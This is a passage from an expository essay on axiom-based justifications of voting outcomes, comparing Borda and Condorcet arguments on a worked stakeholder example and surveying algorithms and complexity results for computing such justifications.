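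Cailloux and Endriss (2016), in *Arguing about Voting Rules*, had already imagined a program that presents these steps to a user as questions. Should *a* win if only the first voter takes part? Should there be a tie if only the other two take part? Given that tie, should the first voter's ballot decide? A user who answers yes to all three has agreed that *a* should win, without having to consider any axiom in its general form. If she answers no to any of them, the program can look for another argument.

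### One basis cannot support two outcomes

Suppose a single normative basis justified both a and b on the same profile. By nontriviality, some voting rule satisfies every axiom in the basis. By relevance, each step of both explanations is an instance of one of those axioms, so this rule satisfies all the steps. By explanatoriness, the steps of one explanation then force the rule to return a, and the steps of the other force it to return b. But a voting rule returns exactly one outcome for each profile, so no such basis can exist.

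The same proof works if one basis contains the other. It also implies that when two justifications support different outcomes, no voting rule can satisfy both bases, because if one did, the combined basis would justify both outcomes. So a participant who finds both arguments attractive has to give up at least one axiom.

### Rival justifications for the chatbot

On the chatbot profile, the justification of a consists of a single instance of the Condorcet principle.

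Supporters of b need a longer argument, which begins by imagining six more votes.

| Ranking | Real votes | Imaginary votes |
|---|---|---|
| abc | 3 | 0 |
| bca | 2 | 0 |
| acb | 0 | 2 |
| cba | 0 | 2 |
| bac | 0 | 2 |

1. The imaginary votes form two copies of the cycle acb, cba, bac. Anonymity and neutrality make each cycle tie three ways. By reinforcement, all six votes together also tie three ways.
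2. Among all eleven votes, eight form opposite pairs. Two abc votes face two cba votes, and two bca votes face two acb votes. Every head-to-head comparison within the eight is level, so by cancellation they tie three ways.
3. The other three votes are abc, bac and bac. One bac vote alone elects b, by faithfulness. The remaining pair, abc and bac, elects both a and b by the Pareto principle, anonymity and neutrality, as in the earlier impossibility proof. Only b wins in both groups, so by reinforcement the three votes elect b.
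4. Reinforcement then combines these three votes with the eight tied ones, and b wins among all eleven.
5. The eleven votes are also the five real ones plus the six imaginary ones. Since the six tie three ways, whatever wins among the five is also a winner among the six, and reinforcement requires the eleven to elect exactly what the five elect. The eleven elect b, so the five must elect b.

The normative basis has six axioms: anonymity, neutrality, faithfulness, the Pareto principle, cancellation and reinforcement. The Borda rule satisfies them all, so the basis is nontrivial. The four that characterise the Borda rule in Young's theorem would be enough, but using all six shortens the argument.

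Cailloux and Endriss proved that an argument of this general kind exists for every outcome of the Borda rule, and gave an algorithm that builds it. They replaced some of Young's axioms with more concrete ones, such as a direct requirement that cycles tie, because people can judge specific cases more easily and the proofs become shorter. The proofs can still be long. In one example, two voters rank four alternatives abdc and cbad, and the Borda rule declares a tie between a and b. The derivation takes 16 lines and uses an imaginary election with 30 votes.

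A supporter of a who wants to resist the argument for b should focus on step 5. She has no reason to deny that b wins among the eleven votes, because b is the Condorcet winner there, beating a by 6 to 5 and c by 7 to 4. But she can object that the six added votes are not neutral between a and b, since four of them rank b above a and they turned a 3 to 2 majority for a into a 6 to 5 majority for b. Supporters of b can reply that these six votes form a cycle, which favours b over a only in the way that it favours a over c and c over b. The cycle gives no policy an overall advantage, so in their view adding or removing it should not change the winner.

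### Votes that nobody cast

The majority may also object that the organisers invented six people to defeat it. Boixel and Endriss have some sympathy with this objection. They restrict reinforcement to groups of actual voters, which they consider reasonable when explaining a decision to human users. They say arguments involving additional voters have "very limited intuitive appeal".

The proof about single bases shows that the organisers could not have changed the winner by choosing different imaginary votes. The six axioms are compatible, so b is the only winner they can justify on the chatbot profile. Adding the opposite cycle (abc, bca, cab) twice would have widened a's lead over b to 7 to 4, but it could not have justified electing a. At most, a different choice might have failed to produce a proof.

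The imaginary votes test whether a voting rule treats related elections consistently and are not added to the count. The rule already commits the group to an outcome for every possible set of ballots. That seems a good defence of the logic, but it does little to help a participant who finds the argument hard to follow.

The argument for b does not need additional people. Suppose one stakeholder has the ranking abc and another has bca, and imagine that the other three held acb, cba and bac. Those three ballots produce a tie between a, b and c. Among all five ballots, abc cancels cba and bca cancels acb. Only bac remains, so b wins. By the reasoning of step 5, the original pair must also elect b.

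The three stakeholders outside that pair have the rankings abc, abc and bca. If the pair had instead held bac and cab, those two opposite rankings would tie. The resulting five ballots can also be divided into the cycle abc, bca, cab, which ties, and the pair abc and bac, which elects a and b. The three stakeholders alone must therefore elect a and b. Only b wins in both this trio and the real pair, so reinforcement elects b when the two groups are combined.

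This version satisfies Boixel and Endriss's restriction on reinforcement because it involves nobody outside the group. It still assigns people rankings they do not hold, and some participants may dislike that more than adding invented people.

In some elections, the supporters of the Borda winner can form all their groups from ballots that people actually cast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* reproduces an example that Condorcet published in 1785, with 81 voters:

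| Ranking | Voters |
|---|---|
| abc | 30 |
| acb | 1 |
| bac | 29 |
| bca | 10 |
| cab | 10 |
| cba | 1 |

Here a beats b by 41 votes to 40 and c by 60 to 21, but b wins under the Borda rule by 109 points to 101. Of the voters, 33 can be divided into groups of three whose rankings form a cycle. Ten groups hold abc, bca and cab, one holds acb, cba and bac, and each group produces a three-way tie. Of the other 48 voters, 20 hold abc and 28 hold bac. The 20 abc voters and 20 of the bac voters together produce a tie between a and b, and the remaining eight bac voters elect b. By reinforcement, b therefore wins in the whole electorate.

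To dispute this result, supporters of the Condorcet winner have to reject reinforcement itself, in particular the idea that adding a tied group to a larger one does not change the outcome. They cannot object to imaginary voters here. The disagreement over reinforcement also underlies the argument about the chatbot, where the imaginary votes only make it easier to object.

### How much the axioms explain in very small elections

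Boixel and Endriss tested their definition on the 216 profiles with three voters and three alternatives. Each profile has seven possible outcomes: three single winners, three two-way ties and one three-way tie. Their corpus was the seven axioms introduced earlier, with reinforcement restricted to actual voters. Because many profiles differ only in the names of voters or alternatives, they ran their program on one profile from each of ten classes. The program did not fully automate every case, so they processed some results by hand.

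The Condorcet principle immediately justifies the winner in the 204 profiles that have a Condorcet winner. Boixel and Endriss wanted to know which of these winners the other six axioms could justify without it, partly because critics dispute the principle and partly because they thought it might be better understood as describing a family of voting rules than as a basic norm. The six axioms justified the same winner in 168 of the 204 profiles.

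| Profiles | What the ballots look like | A basis that justifies the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | All three voters have the same favourite | Pareto principle |
| 90 | Two voters cancel out, so the third decides | Faithfulness, cancellation, reinforcement |
| 54 | Two voters tie between two alternatives, and the third breaks the tie | Anonymity, neutrality, Pareto principle, reinforcement |
| 36 | Neither unanimity nor a suitable tie | None found |

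No search could have succeeded for the 18 of the 36 failures in which the Borda rule produces a tie. The Borda rule satisfies the six axioms, so in these profiles the axioms do not imply that the Condorcet winner wins alone.

In the other 12 of the 216 profiles, the three ballots form a cycle. Anonymity and neutrality justify a three-way tie in these profiles, and the program found no justification for a single winner. This makes sense because nothing in the ballots distinguishes one alternative from another.

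The program also found no justification for a rival winner, or for a tie, in any of the 204 profiles with a Condorcet winner. This follows from the choice of setting. Black's rule satisfies all seven axioms there, so they form a single nontrivial basis, and no selection from them can contradict the Condorcet principle. With five voters, the axioms are no longer compatible, and the chatbot profile has rival justifications even under the restriction. Boixel and Endriss also warn that their results may not carry over to larger elections. The experiment therefore gives little indication of how often rival justifications would arise in a public consultation.

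### Defending, discussing and making decisions

Boixel and Endriss propose three uses for justifications. In one, a professional society has elected a president under a rule that many members neither chose nor understand. The election committee publishes the anonymised ballots, so that anyone can check the count, together with a justification of the result. The committee can use whichever axioms members find most convincing, even if those axioms do not characterise the rule. It can also publish several justifications of the same outcome to reach members with different views.

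Justifications can also help a group that has not yet decided. For example, colleagues working on a business strategy might take occasional straw polls and check which proposals they could justify, and by which axioms. Early on, they will probably find justifications for several proposals. If the five chatbot stakeholders did this, they would find that they disagree about whether head-to-head majorities should decide, which is a more precise question than whether a or b is fairer.

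The most ambitious use of axiom-based justification is to make decisions without a voting rule. For example, the members of a new research centre cannot find a rule that has every property they want, so they rank the axioms by appeal. For each decision, they look for the outcome justified by the most appealing axioms. *Voting by Axioms* (Schmidtlein and Endriss, 2023) developed this idea into a full method.

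Their method starts from a ranking of sets of axioms. Given a profile, the group goes down the ranking until it reaches a set that forces an outcome, and adopts that outcome. The group can guarantee an outcome by putting a set that characterises a complete rule at the bottom. If the Condorcet principle comes first and the axioms of the Borda rule come second, the method produces the same outcomes as Black's rule, and policy a wins on the chatbot profile. If the group reverses the order, b wins. The method therefore lets the two camps argue about principles instead of policies, though it does not remove their disagreement.

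Ranking the sets is hard because seven axioms form 127 non-empty sets. Schmidtlein and Endriss suggest asking people to rank single axioms and deriving the ranking of sets from that, for example by placing smaller sets before larger ones. Another option is to give each axiom a number for the effort of persuading someone to accept it, add up the numbers in each set, and place sets with lower totals first. In their example, the Pareto principle gets 1, the Condorcet principle 3 and anonymity 5, so the first two together, with a total of 4, come before anonymity alone.

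Preferring small sets of axioms keeps justifications simple, but it favours the Condorcet winner, because the Condorcet principle can determine the outcome by itself, whereas the argument for b needs several axioms. With the seven axioms used here, ranking smaller sets first elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, even if the group likes the Condorcet principle least. The research centre in Boixel and Endriss's example instead compares sets by their least appealing axiom. Policy b can then win, but only if the group ranks every axiom in some basis for b above the Condorcet principle.

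Schmidtlein and Endriss recommend the method for important decisions in which a fairly small group chooses among a few alternatives. Even there, justifications for different profiles may rely on different sets of axioms, so the method as a whole can violate an axiom used to justify individual decisions. They also acknowledge that its decisions are appropriate only if the axioms are.

### Rejecting the axioms

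A participant might check every step of a justification and still object that she never agreed to the axioms. The organisers cannot answer this objection from the definition alone. In *What's in an axiom?* (2025), Endriss and Schmidtlein explain that an axiom in mathematical logic is supposed to be obviously true, while one in social choice theory is supposed to be obviously desirable. They stress that not everyone has to accept the familiar axioms, and that an axiom may suit some circumstances better than others. Mathematics can show what follows from an axiom, but deciding whether to adopt it requires philosophical or ethical argument, or common sense.

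The organisers can at least let each participant choose her own corpus. Boixel, Endriss and Nardi (2022), in *Displaying Justifications for Collective Decisions*, present an online tool in which a user enters a small profile, selects an outcome and marks which axioms she is willing to see in a justification. In their example, five wine experts rank Amarone, Brunello and Chianti. The Condorcet principle justifies Chianti as the only winner. A user who rejects that principle but accepts neutrality, the Pareto principle and reinforcement can instead obtain a justification for a tie between Chianti and Brunello. (The tool treats all voters alike, so it takes anonymity for granted.)

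Rejecting one axiom can make an outcome impossible to justify. If a chatbot stakeholder excludes the Condorcet principle from the seven axioms, nothing can justify a, because the Borda rule satisfies the other six and elects b. If she excludes reinforcement instead, nothing can justify b, because Black's rule satisfies the other six and elects a. Excluding cancellation also makes b impossible to justify, because plurality satisfies the five remaining axioms other than the Condorcet principle and elects a.

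But rejecting an axiom has consequences for other elections, and an opponent can ask whether the person rejecting it accepts them. Someone who gives up reinforcement must allow that two committees could each choose the same policy and then reject it when they vote together. Someone who keeps the Condorcet principle must allow that a voter can sometimes get a better result by staying at home. Brandt and colleagues recount Hervé Moulin's proof that this can happen under any rule that satisfies the principle. His proof used at least four candidates and 25 voters, and later work reduced the number of voters to 12.

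Cailloux and Endriss discuss such exchanges using the same profile as the chatbot example. An opponent attacks the Borda rule by pointing out that a is the Condorcet winner. The rule's defender could derive b from the Borda axioms, but Cailloux and Endriss doubt that this would convince anyone. They suggest attacking the Condorcet principle with a case that Peter Fishburn devised. In a version with 101 voters and nine alternatives, w beats every other alternative by 51 to 50. Yet nobody ranks w first, and 50 voters rank it sixth or lower. Alternative a comes first on 50 ballots, third on 30 and fifth on 21. Anyone who thinks a should win that election has to reject the Condorcet principle, at least as a universal requirement.

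This is a strong argument against the principle in general, but a weaker one against policy a. The majority can instead use a more modest axiom, that an alternative is the only winner if more than half the voters rank it first. This axiom still justifies a, because three of the five chatbot stakeholders rank a first. It does not apply to Fishburn's case, where no alternative is first on more than 50 of the 101 ballots. Defenders of b would need a separate argument against this axiom, perhaps that a bare majority should not impose a policy that everyone else ranks last.

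Risse (2005), in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*, doubts that such exchanges can produce a winner. Risse compares the Borda rule and Kemeny's rule as ways of extending majority decisions to more than two alternatives, and argues that neither side has reasons that should persuade the other. Even a shared aim of finding the correct answer may not settle the dispute. If each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong about any pair of alternatives, Kemeny's rule selects the ranking that would make the votes most probable if it were correct, while the Borda rule selects the single alternative that would make them most probable if it were best. Both are sensible ways to look for the truth. Risse concludes that several methods can be reasonable in the same situation, so some people lose who would have won under an equally reasonable method.

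## Computing a justification, and how hard it is

A person who knows the axioms can, with some ingenuity, work out by hand why they force the outcome b for the chatbot profile, but an organiser who wanted to justify outcomes routinely would need a program to find such arguments. Boixel and Endriss wrote the first program that accepts any corpus of axioms, and it took up to half an hour for an election with three voters. A later program takes about a second for twelve voters and three alternatives, but slows down sharply with a fourth alternative.

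### From axioms to constraints

The first program treats the task as a puzzle with one variable for each possible profile. Each variable's value is the set of winners on that profile, so giving every variable a value produces a complete voting rule. The program has to include profiles other than the real one because axioms such as reinforcement link the outcomes of different profiles.

With two voters and three alternatives, each voter has six possible rankings. Six profiles contain only the first voter's ballot, six contain only the second voter's, and 36 contain both, so there are 48 variables. For n voters and m alternatives, the number is

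Σ (k = 1 to n) C(n, k) · (m!)^k = (m! + 1)^n − 1

Here m! is the number of possible rankings, k is the number of people who vote, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose them. The shorter form on the right holds because each voter either submits one of the m! rankings or abstains, and the case where everyone abstains does not count. Three voters and three alternatives give 342 variables, and the five chatbot stakeholders give 16,806. A fourth policy would raise that to almost 9.8 million.

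Each axiom instance becomes a constraint on these variables. Suppose profile 1 contains only the first voter's ballot, abc, profile 8 contains only the second voter's ballot, acb, and profile 14 contains both. Faithfulness requires V1 = {a}. One instance of reinforcement is

(V1 ∩ V8 ≠ ∅) → (V14 = V1 ∩ V8)

In words, if the two single ballots have winners in common, exactly those win when both people vote.

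The program then adds the goal constraint, which states that the target outcome does *not* win on the real profile. This is the opposite of what the organisers want to show, as in a proof by contradiction. A constraint solver, which is a general-purpose program for such problems, searches for values that satisfy all the constraints. Any such values describe a voting rule that satisfies the whole corpus but returns a different outcome, so no justification exists. If there are no such values, the constraints contradict one another, and the program has to find which of them cause the contradiction.

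It does this by computing a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of constraints that cannot all hold but could if any one of them were removed. In the earlier election with ballots abc, abc and cba and target a, one such subset consists of the goal constraint and the explanation's three instances, one each of faithfulness, cancellation and reinforcement. Removing the goal constraint leaves exactly that explanation, which has no superfluous instances because the subset is minimal.

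The program records the axiom behind each constraint, so it can read off the normative basis. It then runs the solver again, without the goal constraint, to check that some voting rule satisfies every axiom in the basis. This check is needed because a few instances of axioms can be compatible even when the axioms themselves are not, as with reinforcement and the Condorcet principle in larger elections. If the basis fails this check, the program tries another minimal unsatisfiable subset. Boixel and Endriss proved that this procedure finds a justification whenever one exists.

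Their version took between 5 and 30 minutes to find every minimal justification for one outcome on one profile with three voters and three alternatives. Cases with no justification took the longest. They considered this fast enough for experiments but too slow for an interactive tool.

### Searching outward from the real profile

Nardi, Boixel and Endriss (2022), in *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions*, found that most of the delay comes before solving begins, when the program writes out every instance of every axiom. Solving itself can be very fast. *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation* (2026) describes a formula covering all 14,400 profiles of two voters and five alternatives, each with 120 possible collective rankings. A SAT solver took less than a minute to prove that no procedure treating voters alike can satisfy the two axioms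 in question. That task is easier than computing a justification in one respect, because the contradiction need not be minimal.

Nardi and colleagues first reduced the number of profiles by ignoring voters' names and recording only how many people submitted each ranking. For five voters and three alternatives, this leaves 461 profiles instead of the older method's 16,806, according to *A Graph-Based Algorithm for the Automated Justification of Collective Decisions* (Nardi, 2021), the master's thesis behind the paper. The tradeoff is that anonymity is built into the program.

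They also stopped generating all the instances in advance. The new program runs a breadth-first search over the profiles, treating two profiles as linked if an axiom instance involves both. It begins with the instances that involve only the real profile, such as those of the Pareto principle, and runs the solver on them. If this produces no justification, it adds the profiles one link away and the instances that involve them, then runs the solver again. If that fails too, it adds the profiles two links away, and so on.

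For the ballots abc, abc and cba, the search succeeds after one step. An instance of reinforcement links the full election to two smaller ones, the single ballot abc and the opposed pair abc and cba. When the program reaches these smaller elections, it adds the instances of faithfulness and cancellation that complete the argument.

Given enough time, a search of this kind finds any justification that exists, because every instance in an explanation must be linked to the real profile, either directly or through other instances. Suppose a group of instances had no such link. If the group contradicted itself, no voting rule could satisfy the axioms behind it, and the basis would be trivial. If the group were consistent, the other instances would contradict the goal constraint without it, and the group would be unnecessary. The definition of a justification rules out both cases.

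Two shortcuts make the search faster. Both are easiest to see with positive responsiveness, which is not among the seven axioms used so far. Under this axiom, if a winning alternative rises on some ballots and the voters' other preferences stay the same, it must be the only winner. Suppose raising x turns profile 1 into profile 2, and raising it again turns profile 2 into profile 3. The axiom instances linking 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 imply the one linking 1 directly to 3, so the program leaves it out.

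The other shortcut is to add derived axioms, which combine several steps that often occur together. For example, positive responsiveness and cancellation together imply that x wins alone if raising x on perfectly tied ballots produces the profile at hand. Adding this as an axiom lets the program skip the steps through the tied profile. Afterwards, the program can replace the derived axiom with the original ones. Nardi and colleagues suggest that showing users the derived axiom may sometimes be better, because it makes the argument shorter.

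The shortcuts cut the time for all 222 essentially different profiles with eight voters and three alternatives from about half an hour to less than two minutes. For the 762 profiles with four voters and four alternatives, the time fell from about 22 hours to less than 40 minutes.

### What the faster program could justify

Nardi and colleagues tested their program on every profile of the smaller sizes and on samples of the larger ones. Some samples consisted of random rankings, and others of ballots from PrefLib, an online library of real preference data. For each profile, the program tried one outcome after another until it could justify one. The corpus contained faithfulness, the Pareto principle, cancellation, neutrality, reinforcement and positive responsiveness, but not the Condorcet principle.

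| Election | Ballots | Profiles justified | Average time (seconds) | Longest time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 voters, 3 alternatives | Random | 180 of 180 | 0.9 | 9.3 |
| 12 voters, 3 alternatives | Real data | 180 of 180 | 1.2 | 25.7 |
| 5 voters, 4 alternatives | Random | 113 of 180 | 12.4 | 42.1 |
| 5 voters, 4 alternatives | Real data | 133 of 180 | 7.2 | 40.8 |
| 8 voters, 4 alternatives | Random | 167 of 180 | 155.9 | 545.8 |
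| 8 voters, 4 alternatives | Real data | 161 of 180 | 57.5 | 493.5 |

For three voters and three alternatives, the new program took at most 0.14 seconds. Nardi compares this with the original program, which took 5 to 30 minutes. The comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because the old program listed every minimal justification and the new one stopped at the first. The computers and the axioms also differed. But the old program had to write out all the instances even to find one justification, so most of the improvement is probably real.

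The table also shows how much harder the computation becomes with a fourth alternative. Even when the program ignores voters' names, eight voters can produce about 10.5 million profiles with four alternatives, whereas twelve voters can produce only 18,563 with three. Nardi and colleagues thought that waits of several minutes would rule out a live tool but not a service that emails its answer.

With four alternatives, the program searched at most three links from the real profile, so some of the profiles it failed to justify may have justifications further away, though these would probably be hard to read. The share of justified profiles generally rose with the number of voters. Nardi and colleagues suggest this is because a larger electorate offers more ways to split the ballots into two groups for reinforcement to combine.

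With three alternatives, the program failed only in elections with three or four voters. In one surprising failure, three of the four voters ranked c first (cab) and the fourth ranked it last (abc), yet the program could not justify c. A justification exists, but it uses a profile with five ballots, and the program searches only profiles no larger than the real election. The Condorcet principle would have justified c in a single step.

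Every outcome that the program justified was a Borda outcome. The Borda rule satisfies all six axioms in the chosen corpus (and treats voters alike), so they cannot force any other outcome. The result is therefore not evidence that fairness in general favours Borda winners. The program justified an outcome for every profile with five voters and three alternatives, in at most 1.5 seconds, so for the chatbot profile it can justify b but not a.

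The program also did better in elections with an uncontroversial winner. In Nardi's tests on samples of real data with four alternatives, it justified an outcome for 90% of the profiles where the Borda rule elected the Condorcet winner alone, but for only 56% of the others. *Abductive and Contrastive Explanations* (2024) found a similar pattern for explanations that cite decisive parts of the ballots instead of axioms. Under scoring rules such as Borda's, the smallest explanation tended to be larger when the margin of victory was narrow or the voters disagreed more. Participants seem most likely to ask for a justification after a close or divisive vote, which is also when the programs perform worst.

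### Putting the steps in order

A minimal unsatisfiable subset contains everything the argument needs, but in no particular order. A reader can probably assemble three instances into an argument unaided, but not twenty. *A Calculus for Computing Structured Justifications for Election Outcomes*, by Boixel, Endriss and de Haan, presents a method for turning such a set into a proof. The method adapts the tableau, a standard tool in logic that sets out a proof by contradiction as a branching tree.

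In their example, Abb, Bah and Cus must hold a contest on either Earth or the planet Kepler-452b. Abb and Bah prefer Earth, and Cus prefers Kepler. The proof that Earth should be the only winner is as follows.

1. Assume that Earth does not win alone. The outcome is then Kepler or a tie.
2. By faithfulness, Abb alone would elect Earth.
3. Consider what Bah and Cus would elect without Abb. If they would elect Earth alone, then by reinforcement all three elect Earth, which contradicts the assumption.
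4. If not, Bah and Cus would elect Kepler or produce a tie. Exchange the planets' names on both ballots. By neutrality, the result is now Earth or a tie. But the new ballots are just the old ones with Bah and Cus exchanged, so by anonymity the result must be the same as before. Only a tie fits both descriptions.
5. Abb elects Earth, and Bah and Cus tie, so by reinforcement all three elect Earth. This contradicts the assumption again.

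At each point, the tableau records which outcomes are still possible for each profile mentioned so far. The program can use an axiom instance to remove some of them, split the argument into cases, or merge two statements about the same profile. A branch closes when some profile has no possible outcome left, and the proof is complete when every branch has closed.

The process always ends, and it produces a complete proof exactly when no voting rule can satisfy the axiom instances and return a different outcome. If a branch stays open at the end, it describes part of a rule that satisfies the instances and returns a different outcome. Someone who doubted a claimed justification could use that rule as a counterexample.

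The same instances usually allow many proofs. To choose among them, Boixel and colleagues used answer set programming, in which the user describes what counts as a correct solution and what makes one better than another, and a solver does the search. They could ask for the proof with the fewest steps, for example, without designing a new algorithm. Proofs about the size of the one above took a few minutes to find, although the team had made little effort to speed up this stage. Their first impression was that short proofs with few branches are the easiest to follow, but they left this to be tested in experiments.

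The online tool in which users mark the axioms they accept combines all these parts. Nardi and Boixel built it, and in *Automated justification of collective decisions*, Endriss (2022) invited other researchers to experiment with "small scenarios". The tool searches outward from the profile to find the relevant instances, extracts a minimal set and arranges it as a proof. It then shows the proof one step at a time, next to a table of the outcomes still possible for each profile, and the user can move backwards and forwards. By the last step, only the outcome the user asked about remains.

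If the tool finds no justification, one may still exist, because the search is limited in time and depth. When it does find one, she can rate how easy it is to understand and how convincing it is.

### Hardness in the worst case

The timings above are for particular axioms and small elections. In *On the Complexity of Finding Justifications for Collective Decisions*, Boixel and de Haan studied how hard two tasks are in general: checking whether a proposed justification is correct, and deciding whether any justification exists for a given outcome. For each task, they considered input that lists every axiom instance and input that states the axioms in general form ("for every profile and every pair of alternatives ..."), which takes far less space.

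| Task | Every instance listed | Axioms in general form |
|---|---|---|
| Checking a justification | DP-complete | NEXP-hard |
| Deciding whether one exists | Complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy | NEXP-hard |

These labels refer to classes of problems. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be efficiently translated into it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and coNP contains those where a "no" has one. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size.

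A problem in DP is to decide whether the answers to an NP question and a coNP question are both yes. Checking a justification is such a problem. The coNP question is whether every voting rule that satisfies the explanation returns the target outcome, and a single exception proves that the answer is no. The NP question is whether some rule satisfies the basis and whether, for each instance in the explanation, dropping it would let some rule return another outcome. Finding such rules proves that the answer is yes.

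The second level of the polynomial hierarchy contains questions of the form "is there an x such that every y passes a quick test?" Deciding whether a justification exists has this form because a justification exists when there is a basis and an explanation such that every rule satisfying the explanation returns the target.

NEXP is like NP, except that the proof and the time needed to check it can grow exponentially with the size of the input. The results for listed instances would still allow a fast general method if P equals NP, which nobody has ruled out, but NEXP-hardness excludes a polynomial-time method whether or not P equals NP. Boixel and de Haan also showed that an exponential-time program with access to an NP solver can always decide whether a justification exists. Boixel and Endriss's program works roughly this way, and no method can be fundamentally better in the general case.

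The proof that checking is hard translates logic puzzles into elections. Take three statements about x and y: "x or y is true", "x is false" and "y is false". They cannot all hold, but any two of them can. Deciding whether a longer list has both of these properties is a known DP-complete problem. To translate the puzzle, let one profile stand for x and another for y. If a wins on a profile, the corresponding variable is true, and if b wins, it is false. A win for c means neither. The axioms are:

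- On at least one of the two profiles, a or c wins.
- On profile x, b or c wins.
- On profile y, b or c wins.
- Either c wins on both profiles, or each profile elects a or b.

Suppose c does not win on both profiles. Then a or b wins on each by the last axiom, and the two middle axioms rule out a. But the first axiom prevents b from winning on both. So c has to win on profile x, and the four axioms justify that outcome. If any axiom were missing, some rule could elect a or b there. The justification is therefore correct precisely because the original statements clash and none of them is redundant. The same translation works for longer lists, so a fast way to check justifications would also give a fast way to solve these puzzles, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

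Nobody would propose those four axioms as principles of fairness. Boixel and de Haan acknowledge that their results concern arbitrary logical sentences, and familiar axioms may well be easier. In their proof for axioms in general form, the hard part is finding out whether any voting rule satisfies the axioms. With a familiar corpus, somebody often knows the answer already. Boixel and Endriss could skip that check in their experiment because Black's rule satisfied all seven of their axioms.

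Restricting the axioms can also make the problem easier. If each listed instance mentions only one profile, both tasks take polynomial time, because other profiles don't affect the real one. Four of the seven axioms are of this type: faithfulness, cancellation, the Pareto principle and the Condorcet principle. On the chatbot profile, these four can justify a but not b. Boixel and de Haan call such justifications "of very limited appeal", and relying on them would also favour one side of the dispute.

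Allowing instances that mention two profiles is enough to make finding a justification NP-hard. Such instances can express a standard NP-hard problem, which is to colour the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. If each point is a profile, each colour is a winning alternative, and each link is an axiom that requires different winners on two profiles, then finding a rule that satisfies these axioms amounts to colouring the network. Instances of anonymity and neutrality also mention two profiles. Boixel and de Haan still thought that practical methods for this case were conceivable, possibly with some mild further restrictions. Reinforcement would not be covered, because each of its instances mentions three profiles.

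Checking is hard when the instances are given as an unordered set. A person with a finished tableau can check it one step at a time, although the tableau may be exponentially long.

### A thousand participants

The public constitution for Claude involved 1,002 participants and 275 statements. If everyone had ranked all the statements, the number of possible profiles would have had more than 550,000 digits, even ignoring who cast which ballot. The original program could not have written out the constraints for that many profiles. Searching outward from the real profile would not help much. If all the ballots were different, then for reinforcement alone the program would have to consider 2^1001 − 1 ways to split them into two groups, a number with 302 digits, in its first step.

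The hardness results make it unlikely that better programming will produce a method guaranteed to be fast for every corpus and every profile. But they concern the worst case, and a particular consultation may be easy. If one of the 275 statements beat every other in head-to-head comparisons, the Condorcet principle would justify it in one step, and a computer could verify the 274 majorities almost instantly. Nardi makes a similar point about SAT solvers, which routinely handle formulas with millions of clauses even though SAT is NP-complete.

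The number of alternatives probably matters more than the number of people. A thousand voters choosing among three policies can submit only six different rankings, so many ballots are identical and an argument can handle them in blocks, as the derivation of b did in Condorcet's example with 81 voters. Existing programs do not fully exploit such blocks. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (2025), which studies committee elections, reports that SAT solvers perform poorly with large numbers of voters. It instead uses mixed-integer linear programming, which solves problems stated as linear equations and inequalities where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. Boixel and Endriss had already noted that, with slight changes, their method could use integer programming in place of constraint solving, so a similar switch might help with justifications.

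The 2022 timings still appear to be the best published for a general corpus. Slow computation would most harm a group that decides directly from axioms, as Schmidtlein and Endriss propose, because the group has no outcome until it knows which axioms force one. Organisers who use an ordinary voting rule always have a result, even if they cannot yet justify it.

Nardi expects justifications for large elections to be long, and doubts that they would be useful even if a computer could find them. He therefore aimed at small groups, such as a hiring committee, with about ten people choosing among three or four options, who could meet and discuss the argument. Organisers who have already chosen a rule can avoid the general search if someone has worked out a procedure for justifying that rule's winners. One exists for the Borda rule, and the number of steps grows only with the square of the number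 of alternatives.

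## Shorter explanations for particular rules

For the Borda rule, a known procedure builds explanations whose length depends on the number of alternatives but not on the number of voters. Other methods explain a result by identifying the votes that decided it, without using axioms.

### A recipe for Borda outcomes

Cailloux and Endriss set no limit on the length of their axiomatic arguments for Borda outcomes. *Explainable Voting* (Peters, Procaccia and colleagues, 2020) provides one. It uses seven axioms, three of which settle simple elections. The first is cancellation, and the second makes every cycle a tie. The third says that if two voters put the same group of alternatives on top but in opposite orders, and also rank the rest in opposite orders, that group wins.

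Reinforcement combines these simple elections into larger ones. The remaining three axioms follow from reinforcement, but using them directly saves steps in the explanation. They require the winner to stay the same after copying every ballot the same number of times, undoing such copying, or removing a group of ballots that produces a complete tie.

On the chatbot profile, b has 7 Borda points, a has 6 and c has 2. The recipe first builds an imaginary election from three blocks.

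| Block | Copies | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| bac, bca | 1 | b |
| abc, bac | 4 | a and b |
| abc, bca, cab | 5 | a, b and c |

In the Borda scores, b leads a by one point and a leads c by four. These gaps determine the number of copies in the first two rows. The cycles in the last row change the head-to-head majorities but not these gaps.

1. Only b wins in all three blocks, so by reinforcement b wins among these 25 votes.
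2. Among the 25, a beats both b and c by 14 to 11, and b beats c by 20 to 5. These margins of 3, 3 and 15 are three times the real margins of 1, 1 and 5. Three copies of the real ballots, 15 votes in all, therefore have the same margins as the 25.
3. Reverse each of the 25 rankings and add the reversed votes to the 15. Every comparison is now level, so all three policies tie. Add the original 25 as well, and b wins among all 65 votes.
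4. The 25 votes and their reversals tie among themselves. Removing them leaves b as the winner of the 15 copied ballots, and so of the five real ones.

This is no shorter than the earlier argument for b with six imaginary votes, but finding it takes no ingenuity.

Peters and colleagues count a step as one line of a formal proof, either an instance of an axiom or a statement that follows from earlier lines. With m alternatives, the recipe uses at most m − 1 blocks for the gaps between scores and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 cycles, for a total of m(m − 1)/2, the number of pairs of alternatives. Each block adds a few steps, so the number of steps is on the order of m². Extra voters can change how many copies of a block the proof uses, but they don't add steps, because a single step covers any number of copies.

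They tried the recipe on 3,352 rankings of four candidates from the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. The explanation was barely longer than the one for their eight-voter example. It justifies electing Andy Montroll, the Borda and Condorcet winner. But Burlington used instant-runoff voting, which elected Bob Kiss, so the explanation would have helped Kiss's opponents challenge the result more than it helped the city defend it.

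### Why these explanations cannot be much shorter

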